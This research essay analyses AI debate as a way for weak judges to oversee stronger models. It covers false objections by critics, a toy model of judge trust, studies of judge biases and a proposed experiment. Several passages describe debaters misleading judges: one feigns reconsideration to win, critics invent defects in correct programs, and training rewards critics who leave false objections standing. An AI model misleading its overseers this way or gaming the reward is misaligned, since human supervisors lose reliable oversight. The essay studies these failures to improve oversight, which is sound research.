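The program looks for the cheapest mix by running a ternary search on t, the number of machines of the second type. The search compares the cost at two values of t and discards everything beyond the more expensive one, until at most three values remain. This works if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises. But because machines come in whole numbers, the cost can fall, rise and fall again, and the search may discard the cheapest option.

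The critic lists three flaws, the maximum allowed. Its first objection is this one, and it is correct. Its second is headed "Wrong Upper Bound in Ternary Search", but below it the critic admits that the bound "is correct in isolation". This is a false start in the strict sense, and the critic conceded the point despite the ban. The last objection mostly repeats the first, so the critic found only one real flaw.

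The critic then looks for an input on which the search fails. The table gives the cost of each mix in the critic's two examples and in a third case that the critic did not try.

| Example | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=2, P=3, B=3, Q=4, W=6: critic's figures | 9 | 7 | 8 | – |
| The same, correct figures | 9 | 10 | 8 | – |
| A=1, P=2, B=3, Q=5, W=9: critic's figures | 18 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
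| The same, correct figures | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| A=2, P=3, B=3, Q=4, W=9: not tried | 15 | 13 | 14 | 12 |

In the example with W = 6, the critic gets the middle cost wrong and then says that the search works. The search does work, because there are only three candidates and the program checks them all. The critic labels its next example a "Concrete failing case", gets two of the four costs wrong and again finds that the program returns the minimum. That is correct, but the critic thinks the minimum is 10 when it is 15. The critic ends by saying that a case with more steps could go wrong.

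The critic could have found a counterexample by keeping the machines from its first example and raising W from 6 to 9. The search compares the costs at t = 1 and t = 2, which are 13 and 14, and discards t = 3 because 13 is lower. It returns 13, but three machines of the second type would cost only 12. With a single stage and a budget of 12, the program would print 8 when the correct answer is 9. The critic had described this pattern in words, as a false "valley" that makes the search discard the correct region.

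An experienced programmer would accept the first objection without an example. But a judge that can't verify it has to decide whether to believe a critic that has just withdrawn one objection and failed twice to demonstrate another. Arcadia did not publish the judge's credence after this critique, so it is unclear from the transcript how much the false starts hurt the critic's case.

Harsher selection might hurt on this question because the critic doesn't have to find the "carefully chosen values" to claim that they would break the search. It could make the same claim about a program for which no such values exist. When no critique contains a working example, the judge has little basis for telling attacks on wrong programs from attacks on correct ones, and selection may end up rewarding the most confident wording.

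As a partial remedy, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends rewarding critics for falsifiable checks instead of generic disagreement. The tree problem shows that this isn't enough, because the strong critique contained a falsifiable check and the judge still accepted a false number. For programming questions, the experimenters could run the program on the critic's input to confirm that it prints 6, but someone would still need a reliable way to establish that the answer should be 5. A slow program that tries every mix would be enough for the production line, as would a simulated walk for the tree. On questions without such a procedure, the judge has to rely on the debaters.

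### Where other debaters do their thinking

Early debate experiments needed less private reasoning because the debaters mostly had to find evidence, not calculate. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described debaters that could read a passage and each argued for one of two answers before a judge that could not read it. Each debater wrote its argument in one go, with no separate reasoning stage, and the judge received that argument directly. The debaters did not see each other's arguments because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents.

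*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the 2024 study that used best-of-16, also gave its debaters information the judge lacked. Choosing a good quotation from a text is much easier in a single pass than finding an input that breaks a program.

Anthropic's judge also had help from a program that compared each quotation with the passage and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations, but in one published transcript the judge picks an answer whose main quotation is marked unverified.

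Anthropic's update also describes a debater that learned to imitate thinking aloud. Before the researchers started training the judge along with the debater, the debater would begin its defence of a wrong answer by saying that the correct answer might seem right at first glance, but that a closer look favoured the other one. This reads like a change of mind, but the debater used it because it won debates. The apparent reconsideration seems to have made the judge trust the argument more, whereas Arcadia expects false starts to make a judge more suspicious. The difference may be that Anthropic's debater pretended to reconsider its opponent's answer, while Arcadia's critic withdraws its own claims.

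Kenton, Siegel and colleagues separated thinking from arguing in their 2024 experiments on weak judges. They prompted each debater to plan its argument step by step and list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument before writing its own. In the third round, the debater also had to list the criticisms it had received and prepare the best reply to them. The judge saw only the final argument. Arcadia's critic has to do similar work, but the judge sees all of it.

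*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) prompts debaters to leave out any preamble and "just launch straight into your argument", within a word limit. This saves the judge's time, but a model with no other place to think also loses the chance to plan.

In the 2026 training experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues required players to reason privately. A player that did not produce its hidden reasoning in the required format received a reward of −1 instead of the reward it had earned. The word limit on critiques gave the critic another reason to leave out its failed attempts.

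Even with hidden reasoning, a proposer instructed to give wrong answers sometimes wrote things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its visible text, which revealed its intention to the judge.

These experiments used different tasks, models and rules, so comparing their results would not show how much a scratchpad helps. A scratchpad would probably remove many false starts, since a critic could drop a bad objection before anyone saw it. But the critic could still present a spurious objection that it never checked, or one that it knows is false but expects to persuade the judge.

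The judge would also lose some useful information. The weak critique of the tree program showed quite accurately how far the critic had got, including the remark about careful computation. If that work had been hidden, the judge might have seen only a confident claim that the formula was wrong. Such a claim would have led to the right verdict here, but it would mislead the judge whenever the program was correct.

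### Arguing against a belief

Debate researchers often require a model to defend a position it would not choose. The prompt in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* assigns an answer and tells the debater to argue for it "regardless of whether or not you think it is true". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly forbids debaters from conceding or abandoning their assigned statement.

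In these experiments, each debater has its own statement and can look for evidence to support it. Arcadia's critic can only argue that the program fails. When the program is correct, the critic has no alternative answer to defend, so it has to make up a defect.

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, debaters should do worse when they argue against what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* by measuring the models' beliefs before the debates. They point out that most experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, but a debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer isn't lying and may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one.

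The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145 questions. The four models debated each other in three turns of about 200 words each, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, as the judge.

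The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. However, the position a model believes may also be easier to defend, because the judge is a language model too and may share many of the debaters' opinions, especially on dilemmas with a fairly obvious answer. Because some positions are easier, Carro and colleagues had the debaters argue both sides in part of the experiment. This makes contests between models fairer, but if most of the models believe the same thing, it doesn't separate the effect of belief from the effect of having the easier position.

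Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief. It rated the arguments against the belief as better, particularly in clarity and relevance, even though the arguments for the belief tended to win. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used a separate model to select the most persuasive of several arguments. A model used this way might prefer polished arguments for positions that the debater doesn't hold.

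Before some debates, Carro and colleagues told a debater that the judge was someone who would disagree with it. For example, they described the judge as vindictive to a debater that had put duty above retribution. When the debaters could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they thought the judge would like, even though this often meant arguing against their own belief. The actual judge had no such personality, only an instruction to be objective, so the debaters may have given up the side on which they were more persuasive.

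Kenton and colleagues tried something similar on mathematics problems with known answers, instructing the proposer to give a wrong final answer. At first the proposer obeyed but did it badly, even though it could prepare using hidden reasoning. It made unexplained leaps or gave a final answer that its own analysis did not support. As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, apparently because that was an easier way to win.

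Arcadia's critic, by contrast, begins its attack before it has checked the program, so it may have no settled view to argue against. In its strong critique of the tree program, it seems to have miscalculated and reported the result rather than lied. This weakens one of the reasons to expect honest debaters to have an advantage, which is that a liar has to defend something it knows to be false. A critic that hasn't done the calculation can be equally confident about true and false objections.

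Kenton and colleagues allowed the critic to concede in one of their two prompts. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, and it learned the same adversarial behaviour under both prompts because the reward favoured attacking. Removing the ban on conceding from Arcadia's prompt might therefore reduce false starts in an experiment without training, but the ban may be a fairly realistic approximation of what the critic would learn anyway.

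## How false objections affect belief in a later valid one

Arcadia Alignment suggested that false starts make the judge "very suspicious". On this account, the judge treats the critic's mistakes as evidence that the critic is unreliable, and so gives less weight to its later arguments. A small probability model can show when this would happen and how much weight a valid objection could lose. The model and its numbers are invented, so they don't measure the size of the effect in Arcadia's debates.

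### A judge that is unsure about the critic

Suppose every critic is either careful or careless, and the judge thinks a critic is careful with probability 0.7. A careful critic makes a false start with probability 0.2, and a careless critic with probability 0.6. After one false start, each type of critic is as likely to make another as it was to make the first.

The critic may then make a final objection, which it doesn't withdraw. A careful critic makes one with probability 0.9 if the answer is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. A careless critic makes one with probability 0.8 either way, so its objection is not evidence about the answer. Before the debate, the judge thinks the answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

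One false start in a critique lowers the judge's probability that the critic is careful from 0.70 to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18) = 0.44, because the probability of a careful critic that makes a false start is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and that of a careless one is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The final objection then has a probability of 0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.84 if the answer is wrong and 0.44 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.49 if it is right, so the judge's belief that the answer is wrong is 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.49) = 0.63.

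| False starts | Probability that the critic is careful | Belief that the answer is wrong | Judge credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Without false starts, the final objection moves the judge 24 points from even odds. After two, the same objection moves it only 6.

Critics who raise many false objections really are less reliable, so the judge in this model isn't biased when it discounts their later ones. But in training, this discounting leaves the judge with a credence of 0.44 instead of 0.26 in a wrong answer with a real flaw, so the proposer loses less reward for it.

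The model assumes that false starts are equally common whether the answer is right or wrong. This is doubtful for Arcadia's critic, which has only spurious objections to use against correct programs. If a false start were 1.5 times as likely when the answer is right, each one would also be direct evidence that the answer is right. The judge's belief that the answer is wrong would then be 0.53 after one false start and 0.36 after two. With two false starts, a critic that ended with a valid objection would leave the judge more confident in the wrong answer than before the debate.

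The model also assumes that the judge learns nothing from the absence of false starts in a critique. A judge that took their absence as a sign of care would trust the critique more. If the critic had one opportunity for a false start and made none, the judge's probability that the critic is careful would rise to 0.82, and its belief that the answer is wrong would rise to 0.80. But the absence of false starts is a sign of care only when the judge can see the critic's reasoning. With hidden reasoning, a careless critic can also write a critique without false starts.

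### When the judge can check the objection

The judge needs to know what kind of critic it is reading only because it can't tell whether the objection is true. Suppose the judge can check the final objection itself, and that any final objection to a wrong answer points to a real flaw. If the check is 95% accurate for both real and spurious flaws, a confirmed objection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The critic's record then has hardly any effect on the result.

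| False starts | No check | Confirmed by a 60% accurate check | Confirmed by a 95% accurate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The loss of belief caused by two earlier false objections shrinks from 18 points to 2, and a perfect check eliminates it. A check that is right only 60% of the time leaves most of the loss.

Code reviews give some idea of how accurate such checks are in practice. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) contains 1,199 review comments on real software changes, and experts judged 764 of them technically trustworthy. The researchers trained a judge called Sentinel to gather evidence from the code before deciding whether a comment is trustworthy. On 359 test comments it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with about 70% for GLM-5.3 and 57% for Sentinel's own base model. Calling every comment trustworthy would be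 right 64% of the time on the full set, so the base model may have done no better than that. If Sentinel's accuracy were the same for true and false comments, the model above would give 0.90 with no false starts and 0.80 with two, a smaller drop than without a check.

An objection with a concrete failing input should be easier to check than the average review comment. On coding problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in 35% to 70% of cases where the judge accepted a wrong program, it had run only the test cases that the proposer or critic published in the debate. Such a judge would presumably also run a failing input if the critic supplied one.

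False objections could also keep the judge from checking a later one at all. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that use tools, includes a failure category in which a judge given a cue skips a decisive check that it ran without the cue, and its verdict changes as a result. Two false objections could act as such a cue, because a judge that has concluded the critic is careless may not test the critic's third objection.

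### Withdrawn objections and objections left standing

A false start shows that the critic made a mistake and noticed it. The judge's reaction should depend on which kind of critic tends to notice its mistakes.

In the model, a careless critic makes a false start with probability 0.6, which could mean that it raises a spurious objection 80% of the time and withdraws three quarters of those objections. But a careless critic might just as well seldom notice its errors. If it withdrew only a quarter of its spurious objections, the probability of a false start would be 0.2, the same as for the careful critic. A false start would then not change the judge's trust in the critic, and the valid objection would keep its full weight of 0.74. If careless critics withdrew objections even less often, a withdrawal would make the judge trust the critic more.

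If a critic never withdraws a spurious objection and the judge doesn't notice that it is spurious, the objection looks like a second reason to reject the answer. In the model, two objections that both seem sound raise the judge's belief that the answer is wrong to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the valid objection alone and 0.63 for a valid objection after a withdrawn one. The same mistake can therefore help or hurt the critic, depending on whether the critic admits it. If the judge does notice that the objection is spurious, the critic probably loses more trust than it would have by withdrawing it.

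This gives critics a bad incentive, because a model trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to stop withdrawing objections even if it made just as many mistakes.

AI judges seem to let some false claims stand. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models read a group discussion in which four sources disagreed and one backed its claim with an impossibly narrow confidence interval. The models reliably detected such fabricated statistics when they saw them alone, but treated them as valid when they had to weigh several sources. They endorsed the source even in cases where their own reasoning had flagged the fabrication. This suggests that a judge's suspicion doesn't always affect its verdict. The models' reaction is the opposite of the one Arcadia expects.

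Critics that can agree with the proposer make fewer spurious objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic was allowed to agree. For every pairing of models, its errors were more often endorsements of a wrong answer than fabricated objections to a correct one. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges that have to read Arcadia's critics.

### How AI models use a source's record

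The trust model requires the judge to notice that the critic is unreliable and to let this affect its verdict. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested these two steps separately in 13 models.

In each of their scenarios, two observers gave conflicting reports. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it would back. They then swapped the two records, changing nothing else, and measured how far the model's choices shifted. A model that always backed the observer with the better record would score 100 points, and one that ignored the records would score 0.

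| Model | Identifies the better record (%) | Shift when the records change places (points) | Accuracy once a trusted record settles the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 96.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 99.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

If a question has only two possible answers and the sources err independently, a source that is right seven times out of eight is favored 7 to 1 when it disagrees with one that is right half the time. By that standard, the Qwen models should have changed their choice nearly every time.

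Arcadia's main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, belongs to the same family. Zhang and colleagues did not test it, but their results raise the possibility that it would notice a critic's false objections and still give the valid one almost the same weight. However, they counted judges' choices, which would not show every change in the credence that Arcadia measured. For example, a judge whose credence in a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 0.4 would still reject it.

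The wording of the judge's prompt could matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the relevant facts in plain prose at the end of the scenario, the shift rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. It reached about 65 points in both models when the facts were sorted by source and accompanied by a general rule for weighing evidence. Telling a judge to consider how reliable the critic has been might therefore cause a loss of trust that would not otherwise occur.

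The last column of the table supports the idea that a source's record is irrelevant once the facts have been checked. Models that disagreed completely about how much weight to give the record agreed once the facts were settled.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that the frontier models they tested responded to a source's track record. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option, stating how often the claim's source had been right before. The models switched to the wrong option more often when the stated accuracy was higher.

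They also found that models that resisted bad claims tended to resist good ones. Across a mix of wrong claims and claims that would have corrected the model, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a credible source's claim 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. A judge that resists false objections may therefore also be slow to accept valid ones, even when the critic hasn't raised any false ones before.

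In both experiments, the prompt gives the record as a number. With false starts, the judge has to work out the record while reading the argument, and this might have more or less effect than a number.

### Does it matter which objection comes first?

In the trust model, the order of objections makes no difference. The judge ends at 0.56 whether the critic raises its valid objection before or after two false ones. Any effect of order would therefore have to come from something other than a sensible judgement about the critic.

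Psychologists have known for decades that people can give too much weight to either early or late evidence, depending on how it reaches them (*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 2026). Language models also show both patterns.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) put the same piece of evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral text. In four models, the evidence changed the model's stated belief more when it came first. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), however, every model gave more weight to recent messages in an arithmetic task. A judge that favours early evidence would give less weight to a valid objection at the end of a critique, while a judge that favours recent evidence might give little weight to the false objections before it.

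How the judge receives the evidence may determine which of these happens. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models search results in which documents supporting a wrong answer came either before or after those supporting the right one. When the models searched step by step, the order affected the answers of nine of them, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When they received all the documents at once, an effect was detected in only one. Arcadia's judge reads the whole debate at once, so this result suggests that order would matter little to it. But Zhang and colleagues also gave their models everything at once, and found that changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points and Qwen3.6-27B's by 28.

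Order also affects judges who decide between two opposing parties. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in legal cases, eight of the judge models were significantly biased towards one position in the order. Swapping the parties changed individual verdicts more than the models' ordinary inconsistency could explain.

Earlier material can also bias a judge by contrast. According to *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that a model scored a document lower if it had just judged highly relevant ones. If this applied to objections, a valid one would look better after two weak ones, and false objections would help the critic. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Temkit in which the positive or negative tone of earlier turns shifted 12 models' judgements of a fixed item, mostly when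 the model was uncertain, which is when a debate judge most needs the critic.

False objections may affect a judge's belief in a later valid one less when the debate is about code. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that information about an earlier evaluation lowered the scores that seven of eight judge models gave, but the effect was weakest for code review. If the same holds for false objections, results from Arcadia's programming debates would understate their effect on other subjects.

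### Human judges and false alarms

Presentation also affects human judges of AI debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate between two language models about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or anchoring (an attempt to fix the judge's view with early information). These tactics moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average. The estimate for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but its 95% interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4.

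Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap could come from speaking order or from differences between the stories, because the study used only four stories, and the true side spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

In the same study, the 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a rhetorical device picked that side 48% of the time, while the others picked it 63% of the time. People may discount a debater once they catch it doing something suspicious. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had just rejected a side might be more inclined to call it biased.

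There is much more evidence about how people respond to false alarms. Engineers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that few real emergencies are missed, and as a result most alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this can reduce operators' trust until they respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon. In a review of hospital monitoring, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and 4 reported mixed effects. Some staff ignored or switched off alarms, including ones that could have warned them of a patient getting worse.

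The evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warning sounds in both the more reliable and the less reliable condition. It also lists earlier simulator studies in which drivers' compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates.

Unlike a critic, an alarm gives no reasons, so the operator can only rely on its track record or go and check. Operators also hear the same alarm for months, whereas Arcadia's judge reads each critique with no memory of earlier ones. The judge's distrust can come only from the text in front of it, which might contain two or three false starts. But those false starts appear right next to the valid objection, in the critic's own words.

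### Precision and recall in AI code review

Companies that use AI to review code have to decide how many false objections to accept. Precision is the share of a reviewer's objections that are valid, and recall is the share of real flaws it reports. A reviewer that reports every suspicion has high recall and low precision.

OpenAI prioritized precision in the code reviewer it built on its Codex models, to limit false alarms and keep developers' trust, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says the reviewer is needed because AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check. In her talk of the same title, Trębacz reports that 80% of developers' reactions were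 positive, but also that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much.

Caution in raising objections can make a review less complete. In the developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most common problem with AI review was incomplete comments, which 54% of respondents said occurred at least half the time.

Unlike Arcadia's critic, OpenAI's reviewer can explore and run the code before commenting, and it can stay silent if it finds nothing. When a program is correct, the precision of Arcadia's critic is zero whatever it writes. Allowing the critic to stay silent would raise its precision, but it might then fail to object to some wrong programs.

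### When fact-checking makes the judge worse

The table of checks suggests a judge should verify the decisive objection itself, but one small experiment shows how this can go wrong when the judge can check only a few claims.

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, with each copy defending one answer. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the experimenter generated three debates per question. The debaters could read the description of the world. The judge couldn't, but it could ask an oracle, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, whether the text supported a particular statement. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the percentage of debates in which the dishonest debater won.

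| Judge | 0 questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions to the oracle than with none. The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions and wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and received a "no". For example, it asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then decided that this debater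 had the better argument.

Misreading a check can make a valid objection look false. In the invented model, an objection with no false ones before it gives the judge a belief of 0.74 that the answer is wrong. If the judge trusts its check to be 95% accurate and gets the wrong result, that belief falls to 0.13. Such errors would be rare if the check were that accurate, but the judge in this experiment seems to have overestimated the accuracy of its checks.

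The larger judge was already right 98% of the time without any questions, so extra information could lower its accuracy much more than raise it. Its perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The smaller judge's results are more worrying because it had plenty of room to improve and didn't. Part of the problem was the oracle, which a better design could fix, but choosing what to check is a harder problem. A judge that checked only the critic's final objection would avoid confirming irrelevant truths, but it would first have to recognise which objection is decisive.

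### An experiment that would measure the loss

No published experiment appears to have measured how much a critic's earlier false objections reduce belief in a later valid one. Shapira and colleagues varied a stated record, Zhang and colleagues exchanged records between observers, and the studies of order changed the order of the evidence, but none of them compared the same valid objection with and without the critic's earlier failed ones.

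A direct test would begin with wrong programs and a valid objection to each. Each objection would include an input on which the program fails and the correct output, confirmed by a program known to be right. The confirmation matters because both published critiques in Arcadia's tree problem gave a wrong value for the decisive input. The experimenters would then write several versions of each critique, changing only the text around the valid objection. They could use real false starts from Arcadia's transcripts to make the versions resemble what critics write.

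| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Neutral text, then the valid objection | The starting point for comparison |
| One or two false starts, then the valid objection | The loss that Arcadia expects |
| The same spurious objections without the withdrawals, then the valid objection | Whether unwithdrawn objections help or hurt the critic |
| The valid objection, then the false starts | Whether order matters |
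| False starts by a different critic, then the valid objection | Whether the judge distrusts the critic or is just distracted |

All versions should have the same length, so the comparison version needs neutral filler. Otherwise, a change caused by length could look like a change in trust. Even neutral text can change a judge's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant material to their prompts, the effect of order fell from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 points in Qwen3.6-27B.

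The experimenters would compare the judge's credences for the versions of each critique in pairs, preferably as log odds, because a credence close to 0 has almost no room to fall. In the invented model, one false start cuts the odds that the answer is wrong from 2.8 to 1.7, a drop of 0.5 in the natural logarithm. If the drop varied between critiques with a standard deviation of 1, about 32 critiques of different programs would be enough to detect this drop in four tests out of five. A real effect might be smaller and need more critiques.

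At the price Arcadia paid, 10,000 verdicts from the judge would cost less than a dollar. Most of the work would be in preparing and checking the critiques.

Experiments should also test the same versions on correct programs, with a spurious final objection in place of the valid one. If false starts weakened both kinds of objection equally, selection might still favour the same answers. Training would suffer if they mainly weakened valid objections. Experiments should also let the same judge reason before its verdict. If distrust causes the loss of belief, the loss should shrink when the judge can trace the program on the critic's input. It should remain for objections that come without a working example, like the one to the production-line program.

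## Which judges gain from hearing a debate

Most experiments on debate have measured whether a judge is right more often with a debate than without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters who had read a passage argued before judges who could not see it, and the judges did better than under consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a similar result with AI models arguing over hidden passages. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters made their judges more accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those questions, the advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not reliably beat a judge answering alone. In experiments up to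 2024, debate helped mainly when the debaters could show the judge evidence it didn't have.

The 2023 experiment also gave a reason to expect debate to work better as debaters become more skilled. According to its abstract, 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates between people came from mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer with skill. In consultancy, 52% came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which more skilled consultants should do more effectively. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 result that fits this expectation, in which judges agreed with AI consultants more often and were right less often as the consultants became stronger.

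Since then, researchers have mostly shown the judge the whole problem. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, in which a supervisor can read an answer but not check it. The proposer now often writes its own answer, so it can argue for a wrong answer without having been assigned one. Some researchers have also started asking judges what they believe before the debate begins.

### The critic needs an advantage over the judge

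*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, examines when debate helps a judge that can see everything. The researchers used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles in Arcadia's experiment. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic says whether it agrees and why. Both then write two rounds of speeches, without seeing what the other is writing in that round. The consultancy comparison leaves out the critic.

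The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers given that label that deserve it) and recall (the share of answers of that kind that the judge identified). Like the Matthews coefficient, macro-F1 is low for a judge that gives every answer the same verdict. For example, a judge that accepts every answer from a proposer that is right 61% of the time has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

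The table shows the five pairs of models and each model's solve rate, which is how often it solves the problems alone. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Subject | Debater / judge | Debater solves (%) | Judge solves (%) | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checks, consultancy (%) | Judge checks, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
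| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs a lot and the other two not at all. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

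The debater was better at judging answers than at producing them in every pair, including the two that gained nothing, so this doesn't explain why only some pairs gained. The useful predictor was whether the critic classified answers better than the judge could from the answer alone. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the weaker Qwen pair it was 0.7 points better. Suppose a judge labels 75 of 100 answers correctly by itself. A critic that gets 85 right can help even a judge that just copies it. A critic that also gets 75 right can help only if its mistakes differ from the judge's and the judge can tell which of them is right when they disagree.

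The judge must also verify the critique's claims rather than just summarise them. In the gpt-oss debates, the judge mostly reported what each side had said and then chose. Its rate of checking fell from 82% to 31% when a critic was present, as though it were leaving the checking to the critic.

It is less clear than the table suggests how much checking the successful judges did. Their scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, as we'd expect if they mostly adopted its opinion. A judge that checked well should sometimes catch the critic's mistakes and score higher than the critic. In a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported that the judge in the stronger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judges largely accepted the critic's answers, even though the prompt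 told them to work out the answer themselves. But a judge that always accepted the critic's answer would have recalls of 1 and 0, so this judge rejected a fair number of bad critiques. The gap between the two recalls also exaggerates the critic's influence, since the questions that a good critic gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too.

Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers present their two conditions as a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. The size of the gain from debate also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy judge for the stronger Qwen pair improved, and the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Extra computation does not explain the gain, at least for code, because adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and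 debate.

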